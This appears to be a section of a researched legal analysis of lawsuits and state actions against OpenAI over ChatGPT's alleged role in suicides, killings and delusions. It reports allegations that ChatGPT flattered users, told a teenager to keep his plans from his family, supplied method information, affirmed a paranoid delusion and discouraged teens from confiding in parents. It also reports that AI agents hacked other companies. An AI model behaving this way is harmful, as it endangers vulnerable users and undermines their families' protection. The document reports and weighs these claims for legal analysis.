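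## Claims, defences and court rulings in the private lawsuits

No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for a death or injury in any of the private lawsuits. The most useful ruling so far concerns Character.AI, another company's chatbot. Judges will have to rule long before better studies of the harm are finished, and on most of the legal questions they will have to reason from older cases about apps, social media, psychotherapists and a rock song.

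### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. The rule covers only products, so OpenAI has good reason to deny that ChatGPT is one. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC call GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

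Federal judge Anne Conway faced the same dispute in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that its software was not a product because it was not a tangible good. Conway rejected the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

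*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) sets out Conway's reasoning, which two earlier cases help explain. In 2002 a court refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product after a mother alleged that it had inspired a player to stab her son. The court found that the harm came from the game's ideas. In 2022 a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app itself. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

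Design and expression are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a taxi app. When ChatGPT advised Adam Raine not to let his family find something, the harm lay in a sentence, which looks like expression. His parents attribute that sentence to training, memory and the lack of any function that would stop the conversation, which are matters of design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that, unlike with ordinary software, nobody specifically programs what a generative model does. National Law Review suggests that this could make it harder to tie a design claim to a particular reply. But it also helps the plaintiffs, because it makes the reply look less like something a person at OpenAI chose to express.

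California's trial courts have disagreed about whether similar technology is a product. In 2023 one judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl also held that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims continue. A federal judge in parallel social media litigation in California examined each feature separately. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a judge ruled that alleging the Uber app was a product was enough at that early stage, without proof. None of these rulings binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases, because trial-court decisions set no precedent in California.

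If he follows Kuhl, the plaintiffs will lose the product argument and with it their strict liability claims, which would make the cases harder to win. They could still keep their negligence claims, for which they have to show that OpenAI was careless. They have some evidence of carelessness, including OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

### Whether the design was defective

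In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits.

The Raines' lawyers argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him instructions for suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as an attempt to apply familiar law to a novel situation. The novelty could help OpenAI, because in 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. OpenAI could argue that consumers have no settled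 expectations of a language model. That argument seems unconvincing for Adam's last conversation, since jurors don't need an expert to see what was wrong with it. It is more convincing for sycophancy in general, because people expect a chatbot to be friendly, and jurors would need help deciding how much agreement is too much.

The risk-benefit test has an advantage for plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. Applied to the allegations in *Raine*, the test looks like this:

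| Factor | What the Raines allege | Evidence that bears on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The design led to a death | Nobody disputes the death | Nothing |
| Likelihood | The risk to teenagers was severe | OpenAI's estimates of users with suicidal plans | How often GPT-4o answered them dangerously |
| Safer design | ChatGPT once refused to discuss suicide, and still refused to reproduce copyrighted books | OpenAI's old guidelines; the better scores of GPT-5 | Whether the fix would have worked in GPT-4o by early 2025 |
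| Cost | Small, because OpenAI already had the technology | Engineering records and data on daily use | Nearly all of it, until discovery |
| Loss to users | Little or none | Surveys of people who say AI helped them stay safe | A trial that compares the two designs |

The outcome depends heavily on which safer design the jury has in mind. The Raines' lawyers mainly argue for a return to outright refusal, with ChatGPT automatically ending conversations about self-harm. But they also ask the court to require that ChatGPT refuse questions about methods in a way users cannot bypass, which would still allow it to talk about despair. An example with invented numbers shows how different these designs are. Suppose that in one year the existing design causes 100 deaths and prevents 150.

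- **Refusing all talk of suicide:** ChatGPT would cause none of the 100 deaths but also prevent none of the 150. Fifty more people would die than under the existing design.
- **Refusing only questions about methods:** ChatGPT might still cause 20 deaths and prevent 140. Seventy fewer people would die than under the existing design.

On these numbers, OpenAI could successfully defend its design against the first alternative and still lose against the second, so the plaintiffs would do better to emphasise the second, narrower change. OpenAI also could not win just by showing that ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes, because the comparison is with a safer ChatGPT rather than with having no ChatGPT.

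The lawyers also give conflicting dates for the removal of the refusal rule. Early in the complaint, they write that on 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced outright refusals with guidance to give users space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". Later they write that OpenAI removed the rule in February 2025. If the earlier date is right, Adam never used a version with the rule, since he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and his chats can't show how ChatGPT behaved before the change.

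The rule and its replacement appeared in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Editing this document doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model accordingly. The plaintiffs' lawyers say OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through the edits, so they need records that connect those edits to the version that answered Adam. OpenAI can also point out that the 2024 text prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm and allowed it to offer crisis resources. That would help the company show good intentions, but strict liability depends on what the product did.

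### What OpenAI knew and whom it should have warned

A strict liability claim for failure to warn requires that the danger was known, or knowable with the science of the time, when OpenAI supplied the product. A negligence claim depends on what a reasonably careful company would have told people. The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI should have warned about the risk of dependence and the weakness of the safeguards in long conversations, and advised parents on monitoring use.

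Some of their evidence that OpenAI knew of these risks dates from after Adam's death in April 2025. They quote Sam Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman said this on a podcast in July, and he was referring to whether such conversations should be legally confidential. OpenAI did not acknowledge until August that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Neither statement shows what the company knew in April. Dated internal messages about sycophancy or dependence would be much better evidence.

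The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Adam's parents say they would have prevented or monitored his use. Conway accepted a similar allegation in *Garcia*, where the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. At that stage the mother only had to allege this, and a jury might still doubt it. But the obvious step for parents who learn that a chatbot may encourage a suicidal child is to stop or monitor the child's use.

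The argument is harder to make for adults such as Zane Shamblin, because a warning would have had to persuade the user himself. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, so he was at least open to doubt. An early warning might have helped him, though simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that even a warned user can spiral into delusion.

### Causation when the death is a suicide or a crime

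A later act by another person is called a superseding cause if it breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A California appeals court applied this idea to suicide in 1960. It held that someone who negligently injures another person is not liable for the victim's later suicide if the victim understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. OpenAI could use this rule against the negligence claims.

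The families have good grounds to distinguish the older cases, in which a person typically suffered some other injury and became suicidal afterwards. OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to prevent suicide itself, and courts are less willing to excuse a defendant when the harm that happened is the one whose risk made its conduct careless. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT instructions for responding to suicidal users, so it can't easily argue that a user's suicide was unforeseeable.

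Under California's substantial-factor test, the defendant's contribution to the harm must be more than remote or trivial. The state's standard jury instruction adds that conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The Raines must therefore address what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

| ChatGPT's alleged contribution | What supports it | What weakens it |
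|---|---|---|
| Practical answers about methods | The chats record his questions and the replies | OpenAI says he also found information elsewhere |
| Advice against letting his family know | He had raised the idea himself, and his parents say they had no idea | He might have changed his mind, or they might have missed the sign |
| Replies on the last night | They came only hours before his death | He had already reported four attempts |
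| Growing dependence | His use rose to about 300 messages a day | Worsening depression could have increased his use |

The advice about his family is the strongest of these links. The practical answers are a weaker link if he could have found the same facts within minutes. They are still relevant because a search engine would not have adapted its answers to his situation or reassured him while he asked.

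The Raines also have to show that the alleged defect, GPT-4o's sycophantic training, caused the reply. If the model would have given the same advice without that training, the training did not cause Adam's death, even if the advice led to it. Rerunning the conversation on different versions of the model could test this, if OpenAI has kept them. Whether the reply affected Adam is a question for psychiatrists and people who knew him.

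OpenAI's response, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), relies on the teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts. These don't defeat the claim by themselves, since a defendant is responsible for making a vulnerable person worse even if a healthier person would have been unaffected. The jury can also divide the fault between the two sides. If it valued the loss at $10 million and attributed 30% of the fault to the user, for example, OpenAI would owe $7 million.

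The same difficulty is greater when a user commits a crime, because courts are reluctant to blame a company for someone else's decision to kill. Lawyers for Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate say the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News. That argument would be harder to make if the killer had only looked up facts.

### Duties to people who never used ChatGPT

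The law generally doesn't require anyone to stop another person's crime or warn the victim, but a plaintiff who never used ChatGPT can try to show that OpenAI itself made the danger worse. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. He had no connection with the station, but its broadcasts had created the risk. The estate of Soelberg's mother can make a similar argument without having to prove that anyone at OpenAI had read her son's chats.

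Other plaintiffs say OpenAI knew about a dangerous user and did too little. They must show that the company's relationship with the user created a duty to act. The best-known case recognizing such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

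The duty is narrow in several ways:

- It applies to psychotherapists, who have a professional relationship with a patient. In 1988 the same court refused to make a church's unlicensed counsellors responsible for referring a suicidal man to a psychiatrist.
- The victim usually has to be identifiable. In 1980 the court found no duty to warn a whole neighbourhood about a youth who had threatened to kill an unspecified child. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.
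- It concerns violence to others, and a California appeals court declined in 1978 to extend it to warning parents about a patient's suicide risk.
- Other states need not follow it. A Florida appeals court rejected it in 1991.

OpenAI has never examined its users, most of whom it knows only as accounts, so a court could easily find the comparison too distant. But the reasons for the *Tarasoff* duty partly apply. A flagged conversation may contain a threat that nobody else has seen, and OpenAI already employs people to judge such threats and has a procedure for calling the police. A judge could limit the duty to conversations that a reviewer has read, so that OpenAI would not be answerable for every message from a billion users.

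| Case | Did anyone at OpenAI know of the danger? | Was the victim identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Adams, Soelberg's mother | No evidence of it so far | Yes, he described her as a threat |
| Jane Doe, the stalking victim | Yes, she reported him in November 2025 | Yes |
| Tumbler Ridge | Staff reviewed the first account in June 2025 | No named victim is publicly known |
| Florida State University | OpenAI says it could not have known | No named victim is publicly known |

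Doe's case meets both conditions, but she already knew that the man was dangerous, so a warning from OpenAI would have told her little. She wanted OpenAI to ban him, and *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation, Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) therefore puts negligent entrustment first. This doctrine makes a person liable for handing something dangerous to someone unfit to use it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. OpenAI had deactivated the man's account and then restored it, which resembles taking away the driver's keys and giving them back. A court would still have to extend the doctrine from physical objects to an online account. The Tumbler Ridge families would find it harder to use because, according to OpenAI, the shooter opened her second account without the company's knowledge.

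Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State shooting, also pleads negligent entrustment in the federal lawsuit she filed on 10 May 2026. According to Rinkerman, her other claims include negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and she alleges that ChatGPT should have alerted a human to a specific plan. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), she said, "OpenAI knew this would happen." A company can know that some user will eventually commit a crime without knowing which user. That general knowledge may support her defective design claim, but to argue that OpenAI should have called the police about Phoenix Ikner, she needs evidence of what it knew about him.

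OpenAI disputed this point in late September 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff could be Joshi or one of two women who sued in the same court on 14 July, in the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026). The initials in the three case numbers suggest that each case has a different judge, so the rulings could differ.

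No decision on the motion is publicly known. OpenAI's argument about a duty to warn looks strong, because Florida has rejected *Tarasoff* and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company had read the chats. The argument is weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT itself encouraged and helped the gunman. A judge could therefore dismiss the claim that OpenAI should have warned people and let the design claims go ahead.

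### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 covers only content that someone else supplied, and a company that helps create content, even in part, counts as a provider of it. A man who posts a threat on a social network wrote it himself, but OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's replies, such as when it agrees with a man that his mother is trying to poison him.

Developers could argue that a chatbot works more like a search engine or a summarising tool, because it draws on vast amounts of existing text. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* identifies this dispute over authorship as the central question. The developers' argument has some force when ChatGPT repeats a fact from a website, but very little when it offers to draft a boy's farewell letter, since no third party wrote that offer.

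The plaintiffs can also base their claims on OpenAI's own conduct, such as its testing and lack of warnings. This has worked against social media companies, even though they have a stronger Section 230 defence because their users write the posts. In *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024), a ruling in the California social media cases, the judge recalled that several negligence theories had survived Section 230. Character Technologies' main arguments in *Garcia* were about free speech and state law, so that case offers no guidance on Section 230.

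The First Amendment could be a more serious obstacle. Legal experts told the Daily Journal in August 2025 that the outcome of *Raine* could depend on it. American courts have generally refused to hold artists liable for what audiences do. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution". Character Technologies cited earlier suits over music, films and games, and argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

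Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as quoted by Futurism. This left the issue open, and OpenAI could present a fuller argument, for example that people deliberately train the model to express certain values, much as an editor shapes a magazine.

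That argument would be hard to combine with a Section 230 defence, because the more OpenAI claims ChatGPT's replies as its own expression, the harder it becomes to call them information provided by someone else. Relying on users' right to receive information avoids this conflict, but it is least persuasive where the information helped a user die.

Osbourne's song was the same for every listener, but ChatGPT was replying to a boy who had just told it about his suicide attempts. The law also treats helping with a particular act differently from discussing it. In 2014, reviewing the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide as a violation of free speech but upheld the ban on assisting it. A California court that drew the same distinction might protect ChatGPT's bleak remarks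 about life but allow claims over its practical help.

The distinction also matters for the Raines' claim under California's unfair competition law, in which their lawyers allege a violation of the ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. They would have to show that someone acted deliberately, but a model has no intentions in the legal sense, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

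### The terms of use

OpenAI says Adam broke its terms, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also cited a clause limiting its liability.

These terms are unlikely to end the case. California law lets minors cancel most contracts, and Adam's parents, who never agreed to the terms themselves, bring the wrongful-death claim for their own loss. The state's courts also don't let makers of consumer products use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injuries. The terms may be a stronger defence against negligence claims brought on behalf of adult users, who can't use their age to cancel a contract.

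A jury could still hear that a user broke OpenAI's rules, as evidence of misuse. But misuse is a full defence to a product claim only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and trained the model to respond to people who did so anyway, which is good evidence that it foresaw this misuse.

### What *Garcia* changed for OpenAI

*Garcia* never reached a trial or an appeal. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced their settlement on 7 January 2026. Her ruling applied Florida law and doesn't bind a California court, but it remains useful to plaintiffs because it shows that a judge was willing to apply ordinary product law to a chatbot. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let others proceed.

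Conway also let claims against Google proceed, which may matter to Microsoft, now a defendant alongside OpenAI. The mother alleged that Google had supplied technology for Character.AI and taken a substantial part in building it into the product, and that Google's internal research had revealed the dangers. Conway found these allegations enough to support claims that Google had made a defective component and had knowingly helped Character Technologies. To bring similar claims against Microsoft, plaintiffs would need evidence that it helped design or release GPT-4o and knew of the danger. An investment in OpenAI or a contract to supply computers would not be enough.

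The complaints against OpenAI also name Altman. In *Garcia*, Conway gave the plaintiff time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had authority over Character.AI's founders, who lived outside the state. That problem doesn't arise for Altman in California courts, because he lives in California. But running the company doesn't by itself make him liable. The plaintiffs have to prove that he took part in the wrongful conduct, and their public evidence that he personally overruled safety staff is thin.

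### The Soelberg estate's case in federal court

The main federal ruling in a case against OpenAI came on 13 April 2026, when a judge denied the company's motion to dismiss the lawsuit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had asked him to defer to the case that Adams's estate was already pursuing in state court, not to decide whether the allegations amounted to a valid claim. Hagens Berman, the firm that represents Soelberg's estate, announces the denial on its website, where it is easy to misread as a decision that the claim is valid.

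A federal court can defer to a parallel state case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, but only in exceptional circumstances. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg declined to do so. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, because the two estates have to prove different things. He also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer.

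Seeborg's comments on failure to warn could influence later rulings. He noted that the claim depends on which risk OpenAI knew about, and that the risk that a user will harm himself may differ from the risk that he will attack someone else. Evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users therefore won't automatically help the families of people killed by a user.

Two courts may therefore decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. A federal judge has to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule, but the state court in San Francisco does not have to follow that prediction. OpenAI could win on this point in one court and lose in the other until a higher court resolves it.

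### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

Most of the California state cases are in JCCP No. 5431. The Superior Court of California put twelve cases into it on 3 February 2026:

- **Suicides:** the Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Ceccanti and Gordon families.
- **Users who survived:** Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin.
- **Killing of another person:** First County Bank, for the estate of Suzanne Adams.
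- **Later additions:** the DeCruise and Jacquez cases.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen cases after the hearing. The extra one may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the judge left out of his written order because he had no confirmation that its lawyers had given proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination, which lets it answer the same questions once, before one judge. The Raines and the bank opposed it. The Raines had the oldest case and may have hoped to reach a jury first. The February order paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and during the pause nobody could file motions over evidence or continue a challenge to the complaints.

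Judge Ethan Schulman is now overseeing the proceeding. At a hearing on 24 July, he began planning for litigation that could last for years, as Swift reported. By 4 August he had approved the leadership structure jointly proposed by the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four co-lead lawyers speak for all the plaintiffs, with one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. Schulman said he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate. The firms behind the first eight cases were Edelson PC, the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm.

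The lawyers who asked for coordination estimated that preparing those eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records. Coordination lets them question OpenAI's staff once, rather than separately for each case. In large proceedings like this, judges often try a few representative cases first. Both sides then use the verdicts to estimate what the remaining cases are worth, which often leads to settlements.

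The choice of the first cases could therefore affect all the others. In *Raine*, the plaintiffs would have a child victim, detailed chats and a parent who could have acted on a warning. *Brooks* has a complete transcript and a living witness, but a less serious injury. OpenAI would probably prefer a case in which an adult had a long history of illness before using ChatGPT.

No ruling on a demurrer, settlement or trial date in the coordinated proceeding is publicly known.

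## Suits by governments and new legal duties

The families suing in San Francisco have to connect ChatGPT's replies to particular deaths, but a state can win under its consumer-protection law by showing that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Nine US states have sued on this basis since June 2026. Legislatures have also begun to give chatbot providers legal duties that apply whether or not anyone has been hurt.

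### What a state has to prove

Florida, the first state to sue, sets out its legal test in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The wording varies between states, but the contrast with a family's case is similar everywhere:

| | Family's wrongful-death suit | State's deception claim |
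|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alleged wrong | A defective product or careless conduct | A misleading statement, or silence about a known danger |
| Link to harm | ChatGPT was a substantial factor in this death | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable people |
| The user's earlier illness | Can weaken the case | Mostly irrelevant |
| Main result | Compensation for the family | Penalties, usually paid to the state, and court orders |

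Florida's claim is harder to win because courts generally excuse vague boasts, on the theory that reasonable people don't rely on them. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is hard to prove false. Florida also quotes the company's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", which is closer to a statement of fact, though "helps" doesn't guarantee safety. A specific promise is easier to test. If OpenAI tells parents it will alert them to signs of self-harm, a state can check how often the alerts arrive.

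Florida separately alleges unfair practices. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers. Weighing injury against benefits again raises the question of how many people ChatGPT harms and how many it helps, and the available data are not enough to answer it. The deception claims are therefore safer for the state.

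### Florida's criminal investigation and civil suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, with subpoenas to follow, according to the OECD's *Florida Investigates OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in FSU Shooting*. By 21 April it had become a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting. Ars Technica reported that Uthmeier relied on the state's law against aiding and abetting a crime.

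That theory would be hard to prove because Florida law requires someone who aids a crime to intend that it happen. Prosecutors would need to show that a person at OpenAI had that intent, and no public evidence suggests that anyone there knew of the gunman's plan. The investigation can still produce documents that help in other cases. The Florida Attorney General's Office described it as ongoing on 1 June, and no charges against OpenAI are publicly known.

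The state filed its civil suit that day against several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Four of its ten counts rest on Florida's consumer-protection act. The others include negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance, and several of them allege that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Floridians' injuries. Florida must therefore prove causation, as the families must, in addition to deception. The deception claims could continue even if a judge dismissed the product claims.

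Much of the complaint is about reliability. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for running a farm, repairing cars and managing health care, and the state says the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The state's lawyers cite a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The study tested several companies' chatbots, and only on questions about the news, so it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal teenager.

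In its data claim, Florida argues that violating the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is an unfair practice under Florida law. The act requires a service that knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13 to notify the parents and obtain their verifiable consent. The state disclaims all federal claims, presumably to keep the case in a state court.

The parties are likely to dispute what OpenAI knew. The company surely knows that some children lie about their age, but that differs from knowing that a particular user is 11. A child may have mentioned their age in a chat that no employee read. Florida's case would be stronger if OpenAI's age-prediction software had flagged an account as probably a young child's and the company had kept collecting data from it.

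Florida asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as one. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. With assumed numbers in those ranges, the maximum would be:

- **One violation per advertisement, for 50 advertisements:** $500,000
- **One per child under 13, for 20,000 children:** $200 million
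- **One per user, for two million users:** $20 billion

No ruling in the civil case is publicly known.

### The eight suits of 14 October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so the complaints are not the results of eight independent investigations.

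The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety. Their examples include its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also say OpenAI claimed to test ChatGPT adequately while rushing out releases. OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 supports their claim about testing.

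The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites other people's lawsuits, including one by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Citing another complaint adds no evidence of what happened. It can show that OpenAI had notice of a danger, but only for statements the company made after that complaint was filed.

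Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends. The alleged discouragement resembles Adam Raine's chats. Several states also object to the collection of children's data, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law. Nebraska's suit also relies on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

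The states also make allegations unrelated to people in crisis, about poor tax advice and AI agents that hacked into other companies. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents. These claims may help the states portray OpenAI as habitually overstating its safety, but they could also distract a jury from the stronger evidence about teenagers.

The attorneys general have claimed more in public than the evidence supports. JB McCuskey of West Virginia said that "there are no guardrails for conversations about suicides, school shootings or self-harm" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). ChatGPT did have safeguards on these subjects, even if they sometimes failed. To win, a state only has to show that the safeguards were worse than OpenAI led people to believe.

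### What the states want and how OpenAI answers

The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They have also asked courts to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can make sure that such systems act in line with human values, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Judges usually fit an order to the violation they find, so a misleading claim about teenagers' safety would be a weak basis for restricting research on future models. Also, nobody yet knows how to test whether a model is aligned with human values.

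A finding of deception wouldn't automatically lead to even the narrower safeguards, because OpenAI could correct a false statement by withdrawing it, without changing ChatGPT. To get changes to the product, the states would probably have to win an unfairness claim or negotiate a settlement.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It says it wants to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that the company will also use three arguments that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made in similar cases. They are less effective against a deception claim than against a family's suit:

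- **ChatGPT's replies are protected speech.** The states can base their deception claims on OpenAI's own marketing, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.
- **The users were already in crisis.** This bears on who caused a death, not on whether OpenAI described its product accurately.
- **OpenAI has added protections.** This may reduce the need for a court order, but it doesn't make an earlier statement true.

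Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI made specific promises at the launch, and Common Sense Media's test suggests that it didn't keep some of them. The states could add those results to their cases as evidence.

Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, emphasized an interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark sounds callous, but it is hard to use as evidence of deception because Altman was openly acknowledging the risk. The states would have a stronger argument if they compared it with what OpenAI was telling parents at the time.

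### How far the suits follow the cases against Meta

New Mexico's suit against Meta provided the model. The state accused the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million in penalties implies at least 75,000 violations.

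That same month Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion that resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children. The suits against OpenAI rely on much the same theory, including the claims about children's data, but focus on sycophancy instead of the features that kept teenagers scrolling.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October, however, have much less leverage than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The eight states have about 24 million people, roughly 7% of the US population, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. OpenAI could afford to fight them for years, but that would change if many of the states now investigating the company also sued.

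### Investigations that have not yet led to suits

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned technology companies in a letter that they would use all their authority to protect children from predatory AI products, according to Orrick (2025). A coalition of attorneys general sent another warning that December. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states want records on sycophancy, advertising, health data, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people.

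A subpoena demands information and doesn't mean that the states have found wrongdoing, as Uko notes in the technology site Tom's Hardware. But it lets the attorneys general read OpenAI's documents before deciding whether to sue, while the families had to sue before they could demand internal records. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

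The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is also investigating. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, possibly including OpenAI. No FTC complaint against OpenAI is publicly known.

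If the FTC brings a case, the first result may be an order rather than a large fine. The agency generally can't impose civil penalties for a company's first deceptive statement, although it can for violations of the children's privacy rules. Once a company is under an order, each further violation can be expensive. An order could therefore restrain OpenAI for years even if it cost the company nothing at first.

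### British Columbia's suit

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging that the company had a duty to warn the police. The suit is closer to the families' cases than to the American states', because the province can't rely on misleading statements alone. It has to persuade a court that the duty existed and that a warning would have made a difference.

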